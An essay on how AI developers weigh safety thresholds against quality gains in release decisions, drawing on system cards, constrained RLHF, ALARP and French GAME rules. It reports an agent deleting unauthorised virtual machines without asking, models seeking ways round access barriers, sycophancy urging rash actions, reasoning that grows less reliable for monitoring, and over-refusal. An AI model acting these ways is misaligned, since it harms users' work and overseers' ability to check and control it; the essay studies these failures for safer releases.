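# Trading safety against quality in AI release decisions

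## What a release decision weighs, and why safety and quality collide

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) replace their models several times a year. Before each replacement, they test how useful the new version is and how often it does harm or oversteps what its users allowed. They then make a release decision, which is whether to offer the new version to everyone, restrict it, delay it for more work, or withhold it. This decision is easy when the new version is better on every test, but hard when it is more useful than the old one and fails a safety test that the developer had said it must pass.

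### What developers release and what they check

Most of these products use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write, answer questions and operate other software. A release can introduce a new model or update an existing one without changing its name. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a new version of the model GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers to the company's chatbot, ChatGPT. Users of its programming tool, Codex, kept the July version, so two different models had the same name.

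Smaller changes, such as rewording the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation), also change a model's behaviour, without any retraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol did simulated office work full of ambiguous instructions. Without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, the model produced outcomes nobody wanted, such as unauthorised payments and leaked data, at a rate of 18.8%. With the policy in its instructions, the same model had a rate of 8.0%.

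*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) points out that an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools) can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot can do harm only through the person who reads its answer. Reviewers are therefore assessing a whole system, made up of the model, its instructions, its tools and the filters around it. The version under consideration is called the release candidate, and the release review is the process in which people examine the evidence on it and decide whether to release it.

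OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed models before release at the time. OpenAI used fixed test sets in mathematics, coding and chat as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also talked with the candidate model, which they informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests, mostly about what a malicious user could get out of the model, could block a launch. For the most capable models, OpenAI also checked for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people deliberately attack the system. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those for the old version. OpenAI also had tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than as blocking measures, which stop a release if the model fails them.

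An invented release makes the remaining terms concrete. The figures below describe no real model.

| | Task success | Compliance with harmful test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 70% | 2.0% |
| Release candidate | 76% | 3.4% |
| Ceiling, set beforehand | none | 3.0% |

Task success is a quality measure because it shows how useful the system is. A real example is HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians. OpenAI's system card reports scores of 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. Compliance with harmful requests is a safety measure, a category that covers harmful or unauthorised behaviour and how well safeguards prevent it. The same system card includes another safety measure, the share of test runs in which a model meets an access barrier and looks for a way round it. At maximum reasoning effort, that share was 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra.

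Reviewers have to read safety scores alongside over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests because its safeguards are too broad. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0% on harmful compliance but be useless.

The 3.0% ceiling is a safety threshold, a level that the developer sets in advance and a candidate must meet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual stages of risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, then identifies and analyses the risks, and only afterwards compares the results with the criteria. The invented candidate exceeds the ceiling by 0.4 percentage points. It would comply with 34 out of 1,000 harmful test requests, while the current model complies with 20 and the ceiling allows 30. These are not rates for ordinary use, because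 developers often build such tests from unusually difficult cases.

Meeting the ceiling would still leave up to 30 bad answers per thousand. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a playground, where soft ground and low platforms make serious injuries rare but children still fall. The paper takes its definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither the NIST text nor the Act fully settles what "acceptable" means. In the invented release, the current model also carries a residual risk, of 2.0%, so keeping it would not eliminate the risk.

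### Three ways the two pull apart

Several ordinary ways of making models more useful also make them more dangerous, though a model can be more useful without being more dangerous.

Compliance is one area where safety and quality collide. Users dislike needless refusals, so developers train models to comply more readily, but harmful requests often look just like legitimate ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes giving OpenAI's model o3 two requests for the same calculations for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other stated the purpose more bluntly, and o3 refused. A fireworks technician and a bomb-maker could both send the politely technical version, so training the model to refuse fewer technicians will also make it refuse fewer bomb-makers, unless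 something in the training teaches it to answer differently. Plaut reviews earlier work that includes a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that even further training on harmless examples can erode a model's refusals, though less than training on hostile ones.

Persistence is the second source of trouble. An agent that gives up at the first error message is not much use, so developers train agents to push through obstacles, but some of those obstacles are permissions rather than bugs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the model could not find them where it looked, it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running there and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines may have been lost. OpenAI suspected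 that the model's greater persistence partly explained why such incidents were more common than with its predecessor, and saw a stronger effect when the system prompt stressed persistence, though absolute rates stayed low. The problem continued in a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release. It was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

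A third conflict arises when developers train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people tend to rate agreement highly. A user who proposes something rash may well prefer an answer that encourages it. OpenAI listed urging impulsive actions among the faults of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which had used such ratings as an extra training signal. This conflict is worse than the other two in one respect. User ratings also serve as a quality measure, so flattery can raise the quality score while making the model worse for the user.

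### How strengthening one signal weakens another

All three conflicts stem from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Different signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

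The simplest way to combine two signals is a weighted sum. Write *h* for a response's helpfulness and *s* for its safety, each between 0 and 1:

*R = w·h + (1 − w)·s*

Suppose a model can answer a risky request in two ways. The full answer is useful but unsafe (*h* = 0.9, *s* = 0.2), and the cautious answer is safe but less useful (*h* = 0.3, *s* = 1.0). With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), the full answer scores 0.55 and the cautious one 0.65, so training favours caution. If the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.7, the full answer scores 0.69 and the cautious one 0.51. Training now favours the unsafe answer because the weight on safety has fallen to 0.3, even though nobody changed the safety signal or decided that safety mattered less in itself.

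Adding a new signal can have the same effect. OpenAI judged that several changes in the GPT-4o update, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

Real training is more complicated than a two-term sum, and safety and helpfulness training need not interfere with each other equally. Plaut trained four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) first on safety and then on helpfulness. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after the helpfulness training. When the order was reversed, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained. This is some reason to doubt that helpfulness training always wrecks safety, at least for agents handling mostly legitimate requests, which is what Plaut tested. Most earlier findings that safety erodes concern models that answer harmful requests.

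### Real and apparent trade-offs

One version of a model dominates another if it is at least as good on both quality and safety and better on one. Among all the versions a developer could build, those that no other version dominates form the Pareto frontier. A developer on the frontier can improve quality only by giving up some safety. A developer below it could build a version that is better on both, so it doesn't have to accept the trade-off between the versions it already has.

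Neither of the two invented models dominates the other, because the candidate succeeds at tasks more often but the current model complies with harmful requests less often. This alone doesn't show whether either model is on the frontier.

Nobody can observe the true frontier, but researchers can draw the frontier of a particular training method by repeating the training with different weights on the two goals. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) did this with five weightings between 0.2 and 0.8 on small models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and its own method, RACO, reached a more favourable balance of harmlessness and helpfulness. If changing the method moves a limit, the limit came from the method, though it can still look fixed to researchers who use only that method. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*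 (2026), training a Llama 3 model on both goals at once kept safety above 97.5% but left helpfulness at about 53 to 54%, however many answers the researchers sampled.

Plaut's experiment shows most clearly how an apparent trade-off can arise. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. A second model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. In one task, the agent must increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without being told by how much. A Qwen 2.5 model guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the record, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

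Across all the ways Plaut trained the models, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to one downward-sloping line, which accounted for about 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals together produced another point on that line. But in the training data, which Plaut collected from attempts by 27 model versions, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). Some of those attempts were both safe and helpful, such as looking up the missing information and then acting, and some existing models, including GPT-5.1, scored well on both. So the tasks themselves did not force the trade-off. Plaut leaves open whether it came from the training method, a shortage of data or something deeper. The result also comes from only one benchmark and from models well behind the state of the art.

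Yuan and colleagues went a step further and built the better version. Their method, safe-completion training, drops the hard choice between answering and refusing, and rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. It also multiplies the two scores where the example above added them: *R = h·s*. In that example the full answer now earns 0.18 and the cautious one 0.30, and an answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing however helpful it is. (Multiplication does not end all trading. An answer with *s* = 0.5 can still draw level by being twice as helpful.)

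The team compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, kept it about the same on other requests, and made the safe answers more helpful. Some of the gain in helpfulness may come from OpenAI's rewritten policy on illicit behaviour, which allows general information that OpenAI used to refuse. Even so, much of the conflict between safety and helpfulness seems to have come from training models to refuse outright.

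GPT-6 Astra supports the same conclusion. Eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as a "Pareto improvement", with safer handling of unsafe requests and fewer needless refusals. Sol's overreach was evidently not necessary for its competence. But the same document reports that Astra's written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than Sol's, which makes the model harder to monitor. A model can therefore improve on both of the measures chosen for a comparison and still get worse on a third.

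People in a release review can only choose among versions that exist, so real and apparent trade-offs look the same to them. The trade-off is only apparent if the developer of the invented model can build a version that keeps the 76% task success and brings harmful compliance under 3.0%. Waiting for that version only delays the improvement by some weeks. If no such version is possible, the trade-off is real and more work won't remove it. The developer then has to give up some of those six points of task success or exceed its own ceiling.

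## Whether a quality gain can justify missing a safety threshold

When the trade-off is real, the decision on the hypothetical candidate depends on how the reviewers combine its two results. Multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of choices among options that differ on several measures, distinguishes two kinds of rule. A compensatory rule lets a gain on one measure make up for a loss on another. Under a non-compensatory rule, an option that fails on one measure fails overall, however good its other results are.

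### The same release under two rules

The most familiar compensatory rule is a weighted average. Let *Q* be task success and *H* the rate of compliance with harmful requests, both in percent, and let *w* be the weight on quality:

*Score = w·Q + (1 − w)·(100 − H)*

Subtracting *H* from 100 makes higher numbers better on both measures. With equal weights, the scores come out like this:

| | Task success | Harmful compliance | Equal-weight score | Under the 3.0% ceiling? |
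|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 70% | 2.0% | 84.0 | yes |
| Release candidate | 76% | 3.4% | 86.3 | no |
| The same candidate with more harm | 76% | 8.0% | 84.0 | no |

The candidate beats the current model by 2.3 points, but its score of 86.3 doesn't show that it exceeded the developer's limit on the harmful rate. Even at a harmful rate of 8.0%, more than two and a half times that limit, it would still tie with the current model.

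Giving safety more weight in the average raises the quality gain needed to offset a missed safety threshold, but at any weight below 100%, a large enough gain would still offset it if the quality scale has room. The current model scores higher than the candidate once safety carries more than about 81% of the weight. At 85%, it scores 93.8 against the candidate's 93.5. But if the candidate's task success rose from 76% to 80% and its harmful rate stayed the same, the candidate would score 94.1 and be ahead again.

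Even with equal weights, the result depends on how harm is scored. Suppose the reviewers use a scale where a 0% rate earns 100 points and a 10% rate earns none. The current model then gets 80 points for safety and the candidate 66, and the equal-weight averages are 75 and 71. The current model now wins, although the data and the weights are the same. Someone has to decide how many points of task success one point of harmful compliance is worth. Averaging the raw percentages treats one point of each as equal, which few people would defend if they had to state it explicitly.

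The non-compensatory rule sets a ceiling *L* on harm and compares quality only among the versions that meet it:

*maximise Q, subject to H ≤ L*

The candidate's 3.4% harmful compliance is above the ceiling, so the developer keeps the current model, which has 70% task success. A developer can add a separate ceiling for each kind of harm. However, the rule has the fault of ignoring differences below the ceiling. A model with 71% task success and 2.9% harmful compliance would be chosen over the current one, even though it would give nearly 50% more harmful answers for a one-point gain in task success.

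### Limits and prices in training

Engineers face the same choice when they train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward signal comes from people's judgements of which answers are better. *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) split those judgements in two. One set trained a reward model, which scores how helpful an answer is (*r*), and the other trained a cost model, which scores how harmful it is (*c*). The aim was to make average helpfulness as high as possible while keeping average harm at or below a limit *d*. To solve this, the method uses a Lagrangian, a standard way of handling limits in optimisation:

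*maximise the average of r − λ·(c − d)*

This looks like the weighted sum, with λ as the weight on harm, except that λ changes. As *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains for the same set-up, λ increases whenever average harm exceeds the limit. A developer who uses a limit therefore chooses how much average harm to allow and lets λ rise until the model meets the limit, whereas a developer who uses a weighted sum fixes λ and accepts whatever amount of harm results.

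Separating the judgements seems to have helped in practice. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) found that a model trained on the two kinds of preference did better on both helpfulness and harmlessness than models trained on one. But a safety limit used in training can still allow unsafe answers. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that a limit on every possible answer is very hard to train, so most researchers limit the average instead. Safe answers get negative harm scores, which can offset the positive scores of unsafe ones. For example, nine answers at −1 and one at +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer is unsafe.

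Release thresholds can have the same problem. Suppose that 50 of the developer's 1,000 harmful test requests concern poisons. A model that complied with 25 of those and only 3 of the other 950 would have a compliance rate of 2.8% and pass. A ceiling on the pooled rate prevents quality gains from offsetting harmful compliance, but it still allows a low rate on other harms to offset a high rate on poisons. A developer who wants to prevent that needs a separate ceiling for poisons.

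Later methods tighten the limit in other ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu and colleagues objected that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and sought a guarantee that holds with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a follow-up method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm instead of its average.

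### Reasons to hold the threshold

A weighted average combines gains and losses regardless of whose they are. In the invented release, subscribers get the six points of task success, while the extra harmful answers may hurt people who never used the product, such as the target of a scam. Van Lier and colleagues argue that whether a remaining risk is justified depends partly on who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain redress. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applied a similar idea to its limits on the yearly risk of death. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, on whom others impose the risk. The argument is much weaker when the same person takes the benefit and the risk, as when an engineer runs an agent on her own files. A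 clear warning and a choice might serve her as well as a ceiling would.

Some harms are also permanent. A developer can release a delayed model next month, but it can't take back a leaked medical record. Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, whereas a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if it is contained and easy to repair. That supports rigid ceilings for some measures but not others. If the candidate's 34 bad answers per thousand are mostly crude jokes, there is less reason to enforce the ceiling strictly than if they are mostly instructions for making toxins.

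Another argument against trading safety for quality is that harm is harder to measure. Ordinary use quickly shows how much better a model is at common tasks, but a test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 100,000 requests. For loss of control over an AI system, as Ziosi and colleagues note, there is no relevant historical data. A weighted score adds the quality and harm estimates and gives the total to one decimal place, which hides how uncertain the harm estimate is. But uncertainty about harm is a reason to use a pessimistic estimate, and reviewers can put a pessimistic estimate into a weighted average too. Uncertainty is therefore a stronger argument for a safety margin, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires, than for a ban on trading.

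The people in a release review usually want to release the model. They have spent months on it, and any exception they grant is for their own work. A weighted score gives them weights and scales to adjust, and the rescaling above shows that a small adjustment can change the winner. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the uneven thresholds of AI companies with American aviation, where the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A developer that sets its own threshold also has a conflict of interest when setting it, but a weaker one, because nobody knows yet whose launch the threshold will stop.

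An exception also changes what the next team expects. If a gain of six points in task success justified exceeding the ceiling by 0.4 points this time, the next team can aim for the same trade, and small exceptions can add up over many releases. Still, a limit can withstand an exception if the reason for it is rare. HSE calls its own limits guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and allows "exceptional reasons" for keeping an activity that exceeds them. It has kept its framework despite that flexibility, and in 2025 it had no intention of changing its principles. But "the new model is better" is not a rare reason, because developers build new models to be better, and reviewers will hear it at nearly every release.

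### The case for letting quality count

A ceiling of 3.0% is already a trade-off. A developer that cared only about harmful compliance would have set it at zero, so whoever chose 3.0% accepted some bad answers in exchange for a useful product. HSE openly describes its boundaries as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation, reflecting both people's values and what is practicable. In constrained training, once training settles at the limit, λ measures how much helpfulness the developer gives up to avoid one more unit of harm. If that amount is absurdly large, the developer can't justify the limit just by calling it a matter of principle.

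The limit also makes the decision change abruptly at the threshold. A model with 95% task success and 3.1% harmful compliance would lose to one with 70% and 3.0%, although a 0.1-point difference in harmful compliance doesn't explain why a 25-point difference in task success should be ignored.

Philosophers have raised a more general version of this objection against lexical priority, the view that one kind of consideration outweighs any amount of another. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, applies the view to actions that might cause a forbidden harm. If any chance of the harm rules an action out, almost every action is forbidden, because almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. If only certainty rules it out, the prohibition never applies. Huemer gives the example of criminal trials, where a court that required certainty of guilt would never convict anyone,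 but one that accepted less would, over enough trials, punish some innocent people.

Huemer also objects to the obvious solution, a probability threshold. Suppose a developer refuses any release with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. It has two products, each with an independent 0.8% chance. The rule permits either release, but together they carry a risk of about 1.6%, so if the rule also covers the pair, it forbids releasing both.

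One reply is Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority*, which describes a doctor choosing among three cures whose chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. If a death counts as infinitely bad, all three cures come out equally bad, which is plainly wrong. Smith builds on Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) and proposes keeping lives and lesser goods on separate scales and ignoring risks that are small enough. Deciding which risks are small enough brings back a problem much like Huemer's, which Smith tries to solve by judging smallness by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how probable it is.

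The objection is decisive against strict priority for safety, which would choose a model with 2.0% harmful compliance over one with 2.1%, whatever their quality. It doesn't apply to an ordinary release threshold, such as a 3.0% ceiling, because quality decides among all the models below it. The ceiling still creates a sharp cutoff, and the puzzle about pairs remains. These are reasons to set the ceiling carefully and monitor the total risk, but they don't justify changing the ceiling for each candidate.

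The practical objections seem stronger. Delaying a better model can hurt people. The current model fails 30 times in 100 and the candidate 24. If the product helps nurses check doses, some of the current model's six extra failures could injure a patient. Quality then includes safety, and a rule that leaves out quality leaves out the harm to those patients. HSE makes the same point about electricity, which kills people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. Over-refusal also does harm when a model refuses to answer an urgent and legitimate question.

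The threshold may also be wrong, in which case holding to it protects nobody. A team may have copied it from another product or guessed it under time pressure. Its test may count some answers as harmful that the developer has since decided to allow, as OpenAI did when it rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. HSE admits that fixed limits can push regulators towards worst cases "bearing little resemblance to reality", and that the benefits can come at disproportionate cost.

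### ALARP: no trading in one band, compulsory trading in another

Safety regulators have debated this question for decades. The best-known British answer is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It is part of a framework that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first set out for nuclear power stations. The framework sorts risks into three bands.

In the top band, HSE treats a risk as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits". The operator must reduce the risk or stop, apart from the exceptional cases already mentioned. In the bottom band, below a yearly risk of death of about one in a million, HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. The tolerable region lies between the two, where people put up with a risk for the sake of jobs, cheaper goods or electricity. In this region, the operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it from time to time.

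The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. In the passage that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, the court weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The operator may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice outweighs the risk and there is "a gross disproportion between them". So within the middle band, operators must weigh risk against sacrifice, using a test that favours safety.

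In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a measure that cost £1.5 million for each death prevented. Under ALARP, the operator would probably have to adopt it, because the cost exceeds the benefit but not grossly. HSE sets no fixed multiple for gross disproportion, which depends on the circumstances. It also disregards whether a particular company can afford the measure. SHP Online, a trade publication, reports that Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test in a later case, Baker.

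How ALARP applies to the invented release depends on what kind of threshold the 3.0% is. If it marks the edge of the unacceptable band, the 76% task success is irrelevant, as any higher figure would be. If it is a working target inside the tolerable band, the developer has to ask whether the sacrifice needed to remove the extra harm would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Three weeks of further training would rarely be. Permanently losing all six points of task success might be, since HSE counts productivity losses that result directly from a safety measure. A developer that hasn't said which kind of threshold it set will be tempted to decide after seeing the candidate.

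ALARP also fixes the main fault of a bare ceiling, because the current model, at 2.0%, would not be exempt from improvement. If a cheap filter could bring it to 1.5%, the developer would have to install the filter.

The analogy is imperfect because HSE's limits are yearly chances of death, which it can check against accident records. A compliance rate on deliberately difficult prompts doesn't measure harm, so a developer would need a separate estimate of the harm that follows from each bad answer. HSE also says that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do far better. A developer whose candidates score within half a point of the ceiling relies on that ceiling much more heavily than HSE relies on its limits.

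### "Globally at least equivalent": trading one risk against another

French transport law permits a narrower kind of trade. Under a 2017 decree, any new guided transport system, such as a metro or tram line, must be at least as safe overall as what already exists or as comparable systems. This principle is called *globalement au moins équivalent*, or GAME. STRMTG, the state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, explains how to apply it in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022).

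The word "globally" permits offsetting. If one part of a system falls short, the designer may make up for it with a gain in another part, or with an operating measure such as stricter maintenance, provided there is a justification. But STRMTG separates collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, from individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. A gain on individual risks can't offset a shortfall on collective ones, because collective accidents are very serious and the public is especially averse to them.

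Designers are also not allowed to count the lives saved when people leave their cars for the new line. STRMTG says that counting them would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. Roads are so dangerous that almost any tram would seem safe by comparison. *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (STRMTG, 2025), the guide for automated road vehicles, keeps this exclusion. An AI developer makes the same kind of argument when it says that users would otherwise turn to a rival's less safe model.

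The principle requires more than averaging two percentages, and it has other protections against choosing a convenient comparison. Under the 2025 guide, a reference system must have run for at least two years with a good record, and an approved outside body assesses the choice. Matching an old system isn't enough if engineering standards have since advanced. The 2022 guide describes a purely numerical proof as inappropriate for a whole transport system because too many factors interact.

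For a release decision, the most important point about GAME is that only safety gains can offset safety losses. A faster or more comfortable tram is not allowed extra derailments, and the candidate's six-point gain in task success would not justify a rise in harmful compliance. If the candidate also took unauthorised actions half as often as the current model, reviewers following GAME could weigh that improvement against the rise in harmful compliance. They could not do so if the harmful requests included help with mass-casualty weapons, because they would be using a reduction in individual risk to offset an increase in collective risk.

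AI developers have mostly not decided whether to allow such offsets. Ziosi and colleagues find that safety frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and often don't specify how to combine the results. They also consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The French distinction suggests that it should, at least when the risk is collective.

### Making the trade before there is a candidate

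Defenders of thresholds can answer most of the objections above. They accept that a threshold embodies a trade-off, but argue that the developer should make it when setting the threshold, not in a meeting where a launch is waiting. The people choosing the number can then consult those who would bear the harm, and nobody's bonus depends on a particular result. HSE similarly works on the assumption that the right balance between cost and risk "was struck when the good practice was formally adopted", so nobody has to work it out again for every machine.

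This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency. Accepting 3.0% and refusing 3.4% is no stranger than fining a driver who had an excellent reason to exceed the speed limit. It also answers objections about the ordinary drawbacks of delay, because whoever set the ceiling knew that it would sometimes hold back a better model.

The reply fails, however, if nobody made the trade, because a number that a team copied or guessed reflects no earlier judgement for the reviewers to respect. HSE also makes its own assumption conditional on the accepted practice being up to date. New facts can overturn a threshold that was reasonable when the developer set it. The test may turn out to label harmless answers as harmful, or the candidate may be able to do something nobody considered, such as detecting a disease that doctors usually miss.

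A strict safety ceiling also fails when the current model is no longer safe to keep running while the developer improves the candidate. Suppose attackers discover a prompt that gets round the current model's refusals and raises its harmful rate to 5.0%, while the candidate stays at 3.4% under the same attack. A ceiling that applies only to candidates would keep the more dangerous model running. If the ceiling applies to both, neither model passes, and "maximise *Q*, subject to *H* ≤ *L*" has no solution. The developer could switch the product off. If it won't, the sensible choice is the candidate, because of its lower harmful rate and not its six-point gain in task success.

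Each of these failures involves a fact about the threshold, the test or the current model. Each except the attack would also be a reason to change the ceiling for every later candidate, and a developer unwilling to do that probably doesn't believe the reason. The release as first described involves no such fact. The candidate is six points better at its tasks, but the developer must have expected that kind of gain when it chose 3.0%, so the gain does not justify missing the threshold.

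## Setting the thresholds before the results are known

To settle the trade-off between safety and usefulness in advance, a developer has to write down which measures can stop a release and what level each must meet. It also has to decide how much margin to leave for error, who may change the numbers, and when they become fixed. The level is the hardest choice, and there are three quite different ways to set it.

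### Which measures can stop a release

Developers run many tests on a candidate, and if every test could stop a release, very little would ship. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes explicit which tests can. Protom, an Italian consulting firm, uses it to check systems that answer questions using a client's own documents. Each measure runs in one of three modes. In observe mode, the software only reports a failure. In review mode, it sends the failed case to a person. In block mode, a failure on even one test case stops the release of the whole version. If a test produces no result, the software never counts it as a pass, and either calls in a person or marks the case "not evaluable".

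People can get these settings wrong, so the software also has a fixed safety floor, a list of failures that block a release regardless of the settings. The list includes exposed personal data or passwords, signs of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), and answers that lack the required source documents. If a team set personal-data leaks to "observe" by mistake, a leak would still block its release.

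It makes sense to block a release over a single leaked password, but the threshold for harmful compliance in the invented release should be a rate. Blocking over a single instance would set the limit at zero, which even the current model exceeds.

A measure should also be reliable before it can block a release. Many scores come from a second language model acting as judge. Zeloni and colleagues tested two such judges on spotting answers that the source documents didn't support, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cheaper judge scored 0.603, even though its output was always correctly formatted. The better one scored 0.783 overall, but its score ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the subject area. Protom's judge-based measures therefore start in review mode and may block a release only after the team has compared the judge with human labels on material like the client's.

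The drawback is that tests for the harms that are hardest to measure take the longest to become grounds for blocking a release. OpenAI's deception tests were in roughly this position in April 2025, when the company used them mainly to track progress. Such tests seem better placed in review mode, where someone has to look at a bad result. Over-refusal should be in review mode too, because otherwise a team could get under the 3.0% ceiling just by making the model refuse more.

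*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating agents with both outcome measures, such as task success, and process measures, such as how often an agent breaks its constraints along the way. An agent that finishes its task after deleting the wrong virtual machines would do well on outcome measures and badly on process measures.

### A fixed ceiling or a limit on worsening

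The simplest threshold is an absolute ceiling, like the invented developer's 3.0%. Older industries have long used them. In American aviation, Ziosi and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. But a developer who sets a 3.0% ceiling for a new test has no accident records to check it against and may have little idea whether it is strict or lax.

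A relative limit avoids that question by comparing the candidate with the version people already use. Protom's software estimates the probability that the candidate's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the current version's. By default, it blocks the release if that probability is at least 80% and asks for human review if it is at least 50%. A relative limit can also prevent changes that a ceiling alone would allow, such as replacing a model that has 2.0% harmful compliance with a barely more useful one that has 2.9%. If a candidate's rate could be at most 5% higher than its predecessor's, the limit would be 2.1% and the new model would be rejected.

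Used alone, however, a relative limit fails because the baseline moves. If every release uses its full 5% allowance, the harmful rate after *n* releases is

*2.0% × 1.05ⁿ*

This gives a rate of 2.1% after one release, 2.6% after five and about 3.3% after ten. The rate passes 3.0% at the ninth release, although no candidate was more than 5% worse than the last. A company that replaces its model every two months would reach that point in a year and a half.

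Whether the allowance is in percent or percentage points also matters. The invented candidate's 3.4% is 70% worse than the current model's 2.0%, but only 1.4 points worse, so it would pass under a three-point allowance. Zeloni and colleagues intend each project to adjust the three-point default, and blocking failures override the comparison. But a team that applied the default unchanged to a rare harm would have almost no limit on that harm.

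Ziosi and colleagues describe the same drift across the industry as a "boiling frog" problem. Developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. If two competitors each accept a model slightly worse than the other's, both companies' models can get steadily worse while passing every comparison.

One solution is to always compare candidates with the same named version. "No more than 5% worse than the January model" is then an absolute ceiling of 2.1%. Another is to use both limits, so that a candidate must stay under 3.0% and be no more than 5% worse than its predecessor. But an unusually safe release then tightens the limit for the next one. If a model had 0.5% harmful compliance, its successor's limit would be 0.525%, and a team might hesitate to release such a safe model. The relative limit therefore probably works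 better as a trigger for review, with only the 3.0% ceiling blocking a release.

### Working back from harm

The third approach starts with the amount of harm a developer would accept and calculates the level from it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, worked this through for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the average loss per success (*h*). They do this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, and subtract the second result from the first. They then add up the differences for all types of attack and multiply the total by an exposure factor (*s*), which depends on how widely the developer releases the model:

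*added harm = s × sum of (N·P·h with the model − N·P·h without it)*

The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public API, which lets other companies' software call the model. It is 2 for a downloadable model, because users can copy it and remove the safeguards.

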